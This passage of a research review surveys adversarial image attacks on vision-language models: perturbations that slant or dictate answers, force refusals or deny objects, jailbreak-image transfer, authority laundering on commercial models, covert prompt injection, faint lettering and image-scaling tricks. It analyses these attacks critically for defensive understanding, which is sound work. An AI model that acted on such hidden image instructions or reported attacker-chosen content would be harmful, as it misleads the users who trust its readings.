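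The researchers used ChatGPT to check whether each answer was relevant to both the subject of the photograph and the question. On average, 95% to 98% of the answers passed, compared with at least 98% for clean photographs and none for images made with an earlier jailbreak method. The check rules out nonsense, but it would still pass a relevant answer that misleads, such as a favourable reading of a falling share price.

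The perturbations also changed the models' embeddings more than this suggests. On MiniGPT-4, the embedding similarity between a clean photograph and its perturbed copy averaged 0.580, on a scale where identical images score 1. Two unrelated photographs scored 0.535, while a photograph and a blurred, flipped or compressed copy of itself scored 0.685. The score for perturbed copies was therefore closer to the score for unrelated photographs than to the score for ordinary edits, even though the model could still answer questions about the perturbed copies.

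### Smaller budgets and simple defences

Zhang and colleagues tested smaller budgets only for tone and only on MiniGPT-4. Halving the budget from 32/255 to 16/255 lowered the share of positive answers from 44% to 26%. It is unclear how much of that 26% is due to the attack, because they give the rate for clean photographs as 18% in their main results and 8% in the budget test. When the attack targeted a negative tone, the share of negative answers fell from 33% to 27%, compared with 16% for clean photographs.

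They also tried limiting the total change instead of the change to each value. This limit uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change some pixels a lot if others change little. An L2 limit of 24 gave 83% positive answers, nearly twice the rate at a per-value limit of 32/255. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values between 0 and 1, an L2 limit of 24 corresponds to a typical change of about 16 brightness steps per value. An L2 limit of 6, or about 4 steps per value, gave 25%. How an attacker distributes the changes can therefore matter as much as their size, which a single figure for ε doesn't capture.

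Again using MiniGPT-4, they tested three defences that process an image before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail to make files smaller. Gaussian noise adds random changes to the pixels. DiffPure adds noise and then has an image-generating model reconstruct a clean picture. The figures below are percentages of answers with the intended tone.

| Processing | Positive | Negative |
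|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph, no defence | 18 | 16 |
| Perturbed photograph, no defence | 44 | 33 |
| Perturbed, JPEG | 23 | 10 |
| Perturbed, Gaussian noise | 66 | 32 |
| Perturbed, DiffPure | 23 | 11 |

JPEG compression and DiffPure brought the rates close to those for clean photographs. In Zhang and colleagues' own figures, the share of positive answers rose to 66% with noise, which contradicts their statement that noise had the same effect as the other two.

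The JPEG result is encouraging for scanned documents, since many scanners already save pages in that format. But the attackers in this test hadn't prepared for JPEG compression. When the researchers put the changes in a visible patch, a technique from Bailey and colleagues, 52% of the answers were positive after JPEG compression and 25% after DiffPure. A visible patch is easy to spot, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can be both inconspicuous and resistant to these defences.

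They also tested a detector that compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of slightly edited copies. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for clean images and 0.605 for perturbed ones. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, and similarity varied so much between images that the detector couldn't reliably distinguish clean images from perturbed ones.

### Dictated replies and denied objects

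Wang and colleagues tested their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack on ten photographs, ten target sentences and five questions, for 500 trials on each of four open models. Success rates for individual questions ranged from 78% to 100%. The results table doesn't show which of their three budgets they used, and its figures for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five questions. Such a match is unlikely for two different models, so at least one row may contain a copying error.

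The experiment on objects in pictures is more relevant to document processing. Each model had to say whether a particular object was in each of 518 photographs. The object was always present. With unaltered photographs, the models wrongly said no in 0.3% to 6.7% of cases. With photographs altered at a budget of 4/255, they said no in at least 98.97% of cases.

The researchers computed the perturbations to make the model deny that an object was present, so a denial alone doesn't show that the model got different content from the picture. Some of the longer replies suggest that it did. LLaVA answered that there was no train in one photograph, then described a truck on a dirt road. DeepSeek-VL answered that there was no aeroplane in another and described a distorted, pixelated pattern, apparently in response to the perturbation itself. If the image were a real document, a description of a distorted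 pattern could alert the clerk.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make models do a different task from the one the user requested, such as captioning a photograph when the user had asked for a category. Success rates were 67% to 98% at 4/255, but unaltered photographs already scored 24% to 81% on the same measure. They attribute this to natural overlap between the tasks. For Phi-3, the attack raised the rate of switching from categories to captions only from 81% to 98%.

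Two other attacks would disrupt a service without deceiving its users. At 4/255, perturbed images made the models refuse harmless requests in 88% to 97% of 161 cases. Other perturbed images kept the models writing for at least 10,000 tokens in more than 70% of attempts, so responses took over 200 times as long.

### Refusal as a form of protection

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use forced refusals for a benign purpose in *Leave My Images Alone*. Their tool, ImageProtector, alters a personal photograph before its owner posts it online. If somebody then uses an open model to find out who is in the photograph or where they live, the model should refuse to answer.

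An image's owner can't know what someone else will ask about it, so the researchers compared three levels of knowledge about the question. They computed perturbations from the exact question, ten paraphrases of it, or 50 general questions about images. They tested each version on 100 image-question pairs from each of four collections, asked every question three times, and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was a refusal. The experiments used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and six open models, including the more recent Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL.

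Perturbations made from the exact question produced an average refusal rate of 95%, compared with 91% for those made from paraphrases and 86% for those made from general questions. An attacker who doesn't know the question is therefore only somewhat less successful. Without a perturbation, LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the questions in the main collection. Perturbations made from general questions also made the models refuse 84% of questions that had nothing to do with the image, so they affected the whole request, not just what the model reported about the picture.

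Someone who sends a letter could misuse this effect to stop a model from processing it. Of the four datasets, TextVQA is the closest to documents because it contains questions about text in photographs. With general questions, the refusal rate averaged 80% on TextVQA and 90% on photographs of faces. Qwen2.5-VL refused 74% of the time on TextVQA. This is still far from a test on full pages of type, especially since the researchers shrank images to 224 by 224 pixels for most models.

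The effect weakened over a long conversation. With perturbations computed from general questions, refusals fell from 88% to about 70% as the researchers kept asking LLaVA-1.5 the same question. Adding random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps, cut refusals from over 90% to almost zero. It also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 80%, a large loss for a service that reads invoices. Fine-tuning the model on perturbed images was less effective, with refusals still at around 60% after three rounds.

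This is very different from Zhang and colleagues' test, where a slant survived noise. Part of the difference may be that Zhang and colleagues allowed changes four times as large. The amount of noise and the goal of the attack may also matter. A defence that stops one kind of perturbation could therefore fail against another.

### What each study counted as success

These success rates measure different things, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a more powerful attack. The next table compares them.

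| Study and goal | Judged by | Unaltered image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, exact sentence | Text comparison | 0% | 99% at 8/255 |
| Bailey and colleagues, false fact | Researchers | 0% | 5% at 8/255 |
| Zhang and colleagues, positive tone | Sentiment classifier | 11–18% | 41–44% at 32/255 |
| Wang and colleagues, denied object | GPT-4o | 0.3–6.7% | 98–100% at 8/255 |
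| Wang and colleagues, different task | GPT-4o | 24–81% | 74–99% at 8/255 |
| Shao and colleagues, refusal | GPT-4 | 0% (LLaVA-1.5) | 81–93% at 8/255 |

Exact output is the strictest criterion, since one wrong character counts as a failure. Bailey and colleagues also computed strings of nonsense text that, when included in a user's message, were meant to make the model produce the fixed sentence. These succeeded in only 13.5% of tests, but in most of the failures the model produced the sentence followed by a few extra words, so a more lenient criterion would have given a much higher success rate.

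Making a model refuse is easier because any polite refusal counts as success, and developers have already trained most models to give one. Attacks that aim for a positive tone are harder to assess because ordinary answers are sometimes positive too, so their success rate means little without the rate of positive answers for clean images.

A changed answer that still looks plausible is the most dangerous outcome for the clerk, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the slant appeared in fewer than half of the answers for most goals, even with a large perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues had a much stronger effect with a small budget when they made the model deny objects, but they computed each perturbation for a known yes-or-no question. In a few examples at 16/255, LLaVA also gave the same false answer to differently worded questions on one topic, such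 as who invented the World Wide Web. They don't report how often this works.

### What an outsider would still need

These experiments show that small changes to pixels can control what a vision-language model writes. Five research groups found this on about a dozen open models, and three of the groups tested questions they hadn't used to compute the perturbation. Chance or one badly built model doesn't explain these results.

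Experiments with full access to the model don't show that someone who posts a letter could attack the recipient's model in the same way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues defend assuming full access by arguing that powerful models are openly available and that closed ones may leak. Bailey and colleagues add that many applications run on open models. In those cases an attacker could download the same weights, but would still have to find out which model the recipient uses and how the software resizes the page.

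The attack can fail if the attacker guesses wrong about which model will read the image. When Bailey and colleagues tested images made for LLaVA on another open model, BLIP-2, none produced the target sentence, and images made for BLIP-2 also failed on LLaVA. They then computed one image for LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded in 99.8% of tests on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

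Perturbations that slant a model's answers seem to transfer to other models more easily than those that make it produce an exact sentence. Perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of positive answers on LLaVA from 13% to 47%. Surprisingly, this is more than the 41% they got with perturbations made for LLaVA itself, possibly because they tried ten saved versions of each transferred perturbation and reported the best.

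All of these attacks also used digital images, nearly all of them photographs. None of the researchers printed an altered page, scanned it and gave the result to a model.

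## Tests on commercial models the attacker cannot open

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini private, so an attacker has to compute images on surrogate models and rely on them transferring to the commercial ones. Bailey and colleagues' images failed on BLIP-2 whenever they had been computed on other models, which suggested that transfer would be difficult. Researchers have since made commercial models misjudge pictures with perturbations computed on publicly available encoders, but they have had less success with hidden instructions.

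### How a perturbation can reach an unknown model

The usual surrogates are CLIP models, a family of public vision encoders trained to match pictures with their captions. An attacker takes several of these encoders, E₁ to Eₖ, and looks for one perturbation that works on all of them:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\big(E_j(x+\delta),\; E_j(z)\big)$$

Here z is a picture of what the attacker wants the model to see, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A change that affects only one encoder adds little to the sum, so the search favours changes that affect all the encoders. Such changes are also the most likely to affect an encoder the attacker has never seen, if its developer trained it on similar pictures.

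To see what such a perturbation contains, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, started from a random image and adjusted the pixels until its embedding matched the sentence "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image showed a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with fragments of the words. When they asked Grok 4.2 for a new image based on this one, it produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The pixels had apparently become a crude drawing of the target, which a model not used in the search could also recognise. Because there was no original photograph to preserve, the drawing could be much easier to see than one limited to small pixel changes.

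### Jailbreak images that worked on one model only

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether images could make more than 40 open models give useful answers to harmful requests. They optimised the images for the output text, not the embeddings. An image computed on a single model always worked on that model but never on another, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images computed on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

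Attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models differed only in the amount of extra training data they had received. An image computed on the first raised the score for harmful and helpful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. The effect also weakened as a single model continued training. An image computed after one pass through the training data scored about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Combining eight models closely related to the target usually gave strong transfer, but an outsider has no such models for a commercial target.

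Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the attacker too much freedom. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has roughly 10 to the power of 2 million possible versions, compared with about 10 to the power of 100 for a string of 20 tokens. With so many possible images, there may always be one that works on eight particular models without exploiting anything they share with a ninth. They don't claim that transfer is impossible, and say that a better optimisation method might have changed their findings.

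A later paper with some of the same researchers offers another explanation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two models that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. The first computes its score as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x. The second multiplies that representation by the inverse of a matrix Q, and its weights compensate exactly. Any change to the input then affects both scores equally. A change δ made directly to the internal representation does not:

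$$\Delta_{\text{first}} = w\cdot\delta \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{second}} = w\cdot(Q\,\delta)$$

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best choice against the first model, the second model's score is as likely to shift the wrong way as the right way. The average size of that shift is only about √(2/(πH)) of the first model's shift, or about 1.2% for 4,096 dimensions, a common size in language models.

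Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a change to the language model's internal representation because it reaches the model as embeddings rather than tokens. To test the part of their theory about text attacks, they computed text strings on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others from a family that Schaeffer and colleagues had also used. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, so text attacks could transfer between models of a kind that had resisted transferred images. They also report that image jailbreaks can transfer between models whose image embeddings have a similar enough geometry after conversion for the language model.

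Neither explanation rules out transferable misperception. A vision-language model learns in training to turn the embedding its encoder produces for a picture of a Rolex into words about a Rolex. An attacker who imitates that embedding can rely on this training without knowing how the conversion works, provided that the target's encoder and the surrogates respond to the same visual features. An attacker making a jailbreak image has no ordinary picture to imitate. The image produces unusual embeddings that happen to disrupt one language model's behavior, and there is no particular reason for another model to react the same way. This difference would reconcile the findings, though none of these teams tested it directly.

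Zhang and colleagues also attribute the difference to visual representations that models share, but they are inconsistent about what these are, calling them low-level in one passage and semantic concepts in another. They did not test jailbreaks or prompt injections, so they rely on earlier work, including the two papers above, for the claim that those attacks transfer poorly.

### An old method against commercial models

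For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues used projected gradient descent on several public CLIP encoders at once. The idea of attacking a group of surrogate models to reach an unseen one dates from 2016. The team avoided newer attack methods to show how little an attacker needs. They are concerned about people who trust a model's verdict on a picture, such as users of X who ask Grok whether a photograph is genuine. They call the attack *AI authority laundering* because the user receives the attacker's falsehood as the model's honest opinion.

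They planned each attack by imagining an attacker with complete control over what the model sees, which they call a *perception oracle*. A perturbation of this kind can work only if an honest answer about the substitute picture would serve the attacker's purpose. For example, no picture would make a model with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" to the question "who died today?" But an attacker could perturb a headline about a billionaire's death to look like Musk's face to the model, then ask who it is.

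In one test, the researchers perturbed eight photographs of well-documented events, including the moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, to move their embeddings toward the phrase "fake news". Each model judged each photograph five times. In another test, they perturbed photographs of ten famous people to make each one resemble each of the other nine, giving 90 images. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The table gives percentages, and a dash means the model wasn't part of that test.

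| Model | Event judged fake | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the true person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0 | – | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2 | 84.4 |

The "fake" verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because a model might answer "fake" after detecting tampering, without seeing different content. In a published example, ChatGPT calls the moon-landing photograph altered or synthetic, which is literally true of a perturbed photograph. When the researchers showed Claude, Grok and ChatGPT an original next to its perturbed copy, all three could identify the manipulated one because they detected the noise. Testing photographs perturbed by the same amount toward an unrelated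 target would have helped separate the two explanations. The published results include no such control and don't report how often the models call unaltered photographs fake.

Noise alone is a much less plausible explanation when a model names a particular wrong person, such as Taylor Swift for a photograph of Jackie Chan. The figures of 22.2% to 54.4% are therefore good evidence that perturbations made with public encoders can make closed models report content the attacker chose. The last column is less informative because a model may also fail to name someone in a clean photograph. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing because they refuse to identify people.

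One further test did include clean images. With these, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to depict ten public figures smoking a cigar by a pool and accepted every such request for ten computer-generated faces. When the researchers perturbed the public figures' photographs to match those faces, the model accepted 86 of 100 requests. Most of the resulting pictures they checked still showed the public figure. They suspect that one part of the system uses the embedding to decide whether to comply, while another draws the picture from the visible content.

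Attacks transferred better when the changes to the image were larger and more visible. Hardly any identity swaps succeeded at 4/255, although Bailey and colleagues' attack on an open model produced their fixed sentence in 94% of answers at that budget. Success was much higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong transfer seems to require larger patterns, and they concede that their images are "not fully imperceptible", especially at high resolution. Smaller changes were enough for some goals. At 4/255, perturbing a picture of an Apple Watch to resemble a toy made of sweets made most of the six models recommend a cheaper Samsung watch, though all six had preferred the Apple Watch before.

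The researchers picked the images for their single examples by hand, so the examples show what is possible, not how often an attack works. They describe their success rates as lower bounds because a real attacker could try many images on a model before using one. That is reasonable for someone posting images to a public chatbot, but someone who sends a letter to an office may not know which model the office uses, and so can't test images on it first.

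### Text that resists the perturbation

Images with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models are good at reading. For photographs of medicine packaging, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the budget to 32/255, which lets each pixel value move by an eighth of the brightness range. At that budget, they perturbed a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each called the drug safe in pregnancy all five times the researchers asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

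A long answer can expose the deception. When an image of a packet of the painkiller Tylenol was perturbed to match Roaccutane, Grok warned of severe harm to the baby. Its answer to an open-ended question also named Roaccutane, which a user holding a box of Tylenol would probably notice. The name did not appear when Grok was asked for a single sentence.

The tests most similar to the clerk's letter used two screenshots of news articles. One article reported an arrest for drug dealing, and the researchers perturbed the screenshot so that its embedding matched a picture of Elon Musk. When asked whom the article was about, Grok and Qwen answered Musk every time. Gemini and Llama named neither Musk nor the real subject, and GPT and Claude declined to answer. The other article reported the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki and had his name in the title. Five of the six models, including GPT and Claude,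 answered Musk in every attempt, and only Llama named Ahn.

These attacks worked only under two conditions. First, the researchers had to perturb the whole screenshot. When they changed only the photograph, the models could still read the article, and the attack failed on all of them. Second, the question could not be about the text. When the researchers asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline and identified the person correctly.

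A clerk nearly always asks about the text, such as the total on an invoice or the deadline in a contract. The article test suggests that a model asked such a question would fall back on reading the words, although two screenshots are a small sample. Every substitute Zhang and colleagues tested was a face, a product or a general idea. They didn't try to make a model read one number as another, so their high success rates with photographs are little evidence of whether a perturbation could change a number on a page.

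### Putting a chosen sentence into the answer

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, targeted sentences instead of scenes. Their method writes the target sentence faintly across the middle of the picture, brightening or darkening the pixels under the letters by up to 16 steps. It then adds a perturbation that moves the picture's embedding toward those of the sentence and of an image showing the sentence in white on black. Together, the lettering and perturbation change pixel values by at most 16/255, twice Zhang and colleagues' usual limit. The lettering is slightly fainter than in one of Nagaraja and colleagues' settings, which used no perturbation.

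The test used 100 photographs and 100 science questions with pictures. For the photographs, the user asked for a caption and the attacker wanted a sentence such as "Search ICML website." (ICML is a machine learning conference.) For the questions, the attacker wanted "None of the above" whatever the user had asked. A language model scored how similar each answer was to the target, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success.

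| Goal | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, success rate | 74% | 53% | 81% | 7% |
| Caption, average similarity | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| "None of the above", success rate | 82% | 58% | 79% | 2% |
| "None of the above", average similarity | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Ding and colleagues say that their criterion requires the exact sentence, but their threshold of 0.3 is much more lenient. Even if every failed caption on GPT-4o scored zero, the successful ones would average only 0.46. Many of them were probably loose matches, such as a caption mentioning text about ICML in the picture. The results on science questions are more convincing. On GPT-4o, the success rate of 82% and average score of 0.82 mean that the successful answers must have matched the target almost perfectly. Two weaker attacks in the same comparison never exceeded 3% on these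 questions, so noise alone is unlikely to have produced the target answer.

The success rate for captions on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54% without the faint lettering, and to 22% without the match to the picture of the sentence. In a larger test with 1,000 photographs, the full method succeeded on 65% with GPT-4o, 54% with GPT-5 and 73% with Gemini 2.5.

These results show that hidden words can reach a closed model and replace its answer, but not that the model will act on them. A model that writes "Search ICML website" in a caption has repeated an instruction without searching for anything. Ding and colleagues measured only the text of the answers, although their definition of the attack also covers commands that the model carries out.

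They tested no human viewers either. The August 2026 version of the paper calls the method "relatively more imperceptible" in its abstract but elsewhere still calls the changes imperceptible without qualification. Its evidence for this is a limit on the size of the changes and some sample pictures.

### Text that a model reads better than it should

Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco started with images that already contained a visible but degraded request. In their first study, they showed models 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white, varying the text size and the type of damage. They counted a model as complying if its answer gave any information that could help with the harmful purpose. With 20-pixel letters, GPT-4o complied with 7.7% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 16.4%, compared with 35.6% and 46.6% when the requests were typed. With 6-pixel letters, both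 rates were close to zero.

The images worked better when their embeddings were closer to the embedding of the typed request. Across twelve letter sizes, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the model. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested whether reducing the distance would make a failed image succeed. They computed perturbations on four public embedding models, with a budget of 32/255. The table shows success rates (%) for 50 requests before and after perturbation.

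| Starting image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0 → 16 | 0 → 22 | 78 → 72 | 40 → 54 |
| 6-pixel letters | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 44 → 58 | 54 → 64 |
| 8-pixel letters | 0 → 10 | 0 → 8 | 88 → 82 | 68 → 64 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0 → 8 | 0 → 14 | 86 → 74 | 76 → 64 |
| Heavy blur | 0 → 10 | 0 → 28 | 52 → 72 | 44 → 54 |

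The zeros arise because Balakrishnan and Mendapara kept only requests that worked on both GPT-4o and Claude as typed text and failed on both as degraded images. Since models don't always give the same answer twice, some of these images might have succeeded on a second attempt without any perturbation. That could account for a gain of one request in 50, but it is a poor explanation for Claude's gain of 14 on heavily blurred images, because such images had succeeded in only 0.7% of cases in the full collection.

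These are jailbreaks, so the failed attempts are more relevant to the clerk than the successful ones. The perturbation was computed without access to GPT-4o, but with 6-pixel letters it reduced the number of requests GPT-4o failed to read from 35 of 50 to 10. Refusals rose from 10 to 28, so GPT-4o could now read many of the requests and rejected them.

Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a blog post about the same tests, claims that people still can't read the altered text, but neither the post nor the paper reports testing this with people. The claim is plausible for heavy blur, but people can read rotated text by turning the page, and they could enlarge 6-pixel letters. The post also suggests that such images would get past OCR-based filters, though the paper states that the researchers didn't test detection-based defences.

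SecurityWeek's headline called the changes "imperceptible", but the limit on their size was four times the usual 8/255. The headline also leaves out the starting image, a page of tiny, sideways or smeared writing.

### Seeing and obeying

For a hidden instruction to work on a commercial model, the perturbation must convey the words and the model must then act on them. An attack that only makes the model misperceive the image doesn't need the second step. A rough match to the target is often enough, because a model that mistakes a cheap watch for something like a Rolex will already recommend it.

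Ding and colleagues' comparison with earlier attacks suggests that words are harder to convey than scenes. They report that two existing methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, had made commercial models, including GPT-4o, describe a different natural picture more than 90% of the time. When Ding and colleagues used a picture of a sentence as the target instead, the methods' success rates for captions on GPT-4o were 32% and 42%. The earlier tests may have differed in other ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

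The second obstacle remains even when the model reads the words correctly. GPT-4o refused most of the harmful requests that Cisco's perturbations had made legible. The commercial models that Liu and colleagues tested also mostly ignored harmless commands in page images, and a perturbation that imitates such a page can do no better. An attacker could avoid this limit by optimising the image to produce a chosen output, but Schaeffer and colleagues failed to get attacks of that kind to transfer.

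These results apply to particular generations of models. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, successors to the GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models that Ding and colleagues tested. Most of Zhang and colleagues' targets came out between February and April 2026. Newer models are not necessarily safer. Ding and colleagues' attack worked less well on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o in every test, and hardly at all on Claude 4.5. But with a larger budget and a simpler goal, Zhang and colleagues got both GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to call a dangerous drug safe every time they asked.

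## Faint and rescaled text in deployed products

An attacker can also skip the computed perturbation and write the instruction on the image in letters that people are likely to overlook. Ding and colleagues combined the two methods by putting faint lettering under their perturbation. Lettering alone requires no surrogate model, but the target model must be able to read text in images. The difficulty is making the letters legible to the model but not to a person. They can be pale, tiny or hidden in a busy background, or they can appear only when software shrinks the image for the model.

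### Faint lettering in controlled tests

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, first tested a plainly visible instruction, written across a picture of a tiger, to say "Hello" instead of describing the picture. All the models could read the instruction, but those with up to 32 billion parameters didn't follow it. LLaVA-Next-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models did. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder instruction to act as if the tiger were a cat. Zhu concluded that only large models are vulnerable, but that no longer holds, because Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and much smaller model, carried out 78% of the replacement commands in Liu and colleagues' page images.

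The main experiment used 500 photographs of cats and dogs. LLaVA-Next-72B had to pick the breed from four options, and the hidden text was an instruction to give one particular wrong answer. Zhu's program looked for the parts of each photograph with the most even colour and shifted the pixels under the letters by the full budget, leaving the rest unchanged. For comparison, Zhu computed two kinds of perturbation. One made a smaller LLaVA model give the wrong answer, and the other moved the photograph's embedding toward the average embedding of the wrong breed.

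The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave the attacker's answer. For the perturbations, the first figure is for changes to the original photograph, and the second is for changes made after the software had prepared the photograph for the model, when an outsider can't normally alter it.

| Budget | Faint text | Perturbation from a smaller model | Perturbation toward an average embedding |
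|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6 | 4.2 / 6.0 | 4.0 / 7.8 |
| 16/255 | 65.4 | 4.8 / 8.2 | 4.8 / 11.8 |
| 32/255 | 76.6 | 5.4 / 9.4 | 5.4 / 12.6 |

Without an attack, the model misidentified about 9% of the photographs. With three wrong options, it would have picked the attacker's by accident about 3% of the time, so the perturbations of the original photographs achieved almost nothing. The comparison with faint text shows how much an attacker can achieve with very little computation. It doesn't show that faint text is generally the stronger attack, because Zhu did not compute perturbations on the 72-billion-parameter model itself, due to the cost, and the average embedding of a breed may not resemble that of any real photograph.

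The figures for faint text come from the best combination of letter size and number of repetitions. At a budget of 8/255, letters of size 10 on an image 672 pixels wide succeeded at most 7.4% of the time, compared with 37.6% at size 30. Letters larger than size 30 did worse because they no longer fitted into areas of even colour. Writing the instruction four times instead of once raised the best rate at 16/255 from 48.6% to 65.4%, and writing it eight times added nothing. A typed document has wide margins of perfectly even colour, so it would suit this method better than a photograph, but that advantage may not survive printing.

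Nagaraja and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on everyday photographs and varied the instruction's visibility more widely. The instruction was to output "XXX" instead of describing the picture.

| Lettering | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bright purple, large, 12 different wordings | 73–100% |
| Bright purple, 30% of the starting size | 38% |
| Bright purple, 20% of the starting size | 10% |
| Bright purple, 10% of the starting size | 0% |
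| One colour, 20 steps brighter than the area's average | 41% |
| The same, with an added order to ignore the objects in the picture | 64% |
| Each letter 20 steps brighter than the patch behind it | 19% |
| Each pixel blended with the one behind it | at most 10% |

To write the added instruction, the researchers first asked GPT-4o to list the objects in the picture, then named those objects in the hidden text. This raised the success rate by 23 percentage points without changing the colour or position of the text. Better wording can therefore offset some of the drop in success rate caused by making the text fainter.

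Lettering in exactly the average colour of its surroundings still worked in 18% of attempts. Such lettering is still visible on pavement or water because the letters are flat shapes on a textured background. Blending each pixel separately preserves the texture, and the model mostly failed to read the result. Zhu used a similar method with far more success, possibly because of the even backgrounds, the repetition or the different model. The two studies therefore don't support a general contrast threshold below which a model stops reading.

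Nagaraja and colleagues also sent GPT-4-turbo only the image, with no typed message, so the model had no competing request. *Render Before Reading* found that models follow a lone instruction nearly every time. Zhu's model often followed the hidden text even though it had a typed question to answer. That setup is closer to a clerk asking a model about a letter.

Neither study tested whether people notice the text. Zhu calls the attack "covert enough to evade human detection", but supports this only with a sample picture whose text the paper describes as hard to notice. Nagaraja and colleagues call their pixel-level blending imperceptible. They acknowledge a trade-off between hiding the text and making the attack work. Their figures are good evidence for the model's side of this trade-off, since the methods they consider hardest to see also worked least often.

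### Text that appears when software shrinks an image

An attacker can avoid part of this trade-off if the person and the model look at different versions of the image. To shrink an image, software computes each pixel of the small copy from one or more pixels of the original. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, keeps only one pixel from each block. In the grid below, a dot is a white pixel with a value of 255 and a 0 is a black one. The software keeps the middle pixel of each 3-by-3 block.

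$$
\begin{pmatrix}
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&0&\cdot&\cdot&0&\cdot&\cdot&0&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&0&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&0&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\
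\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot
\end{pmatrix}
\;\longrightarrow\;
\begin{pmatrix}
0&0&0\\
\cdot&0&\cdot\\
\cdot&0&\cdot
\end{pmatrix}
$$

When the software shrinks the original, five separate specks among 81 pixels become a solid black letter T. The more the software shrinks an image, the fewer pixels the attacker has to change. Reducing a scanned A4 page from 2,480 by 3,508 pixels to 224 by 224 in this way would keep about one pixel in 173.

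If the software averaged each block instead, a block with one black pixel would have a value of 227, and the T would be pale grey on white. Averaging gives every pixel the same influence, so the attacker can't put the message into a few pixels that count more than the rest.

Many programs use methods between these two extremes. Bicubic interpolation, for example, computes each new pixel from the 16 original pixels around it and gives the middle four far more weight. When a program reduces an image to a quarter of its width with a common version of the formula and no extra smoothing, the middle four pixels of each 4-by-4 block have a combined weight of about 127%. The other twelve total about −27%, because the formula subtracts a little of the surroundings to keep edges sharp. If an attacker brightens only the middle four by 20 steps, the block's average brightness rises by 5 steps, but the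 pixel the model receives becomes about 25 steps brighter.

Researchers published the first image-scaling attacks in 2019. Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts* credits a paper from TU Braunschweig with the idea, but that paper came out a year later. The early attacks mostly targeted vision systems that accepted only one image size. Many newer models accept more sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large images.

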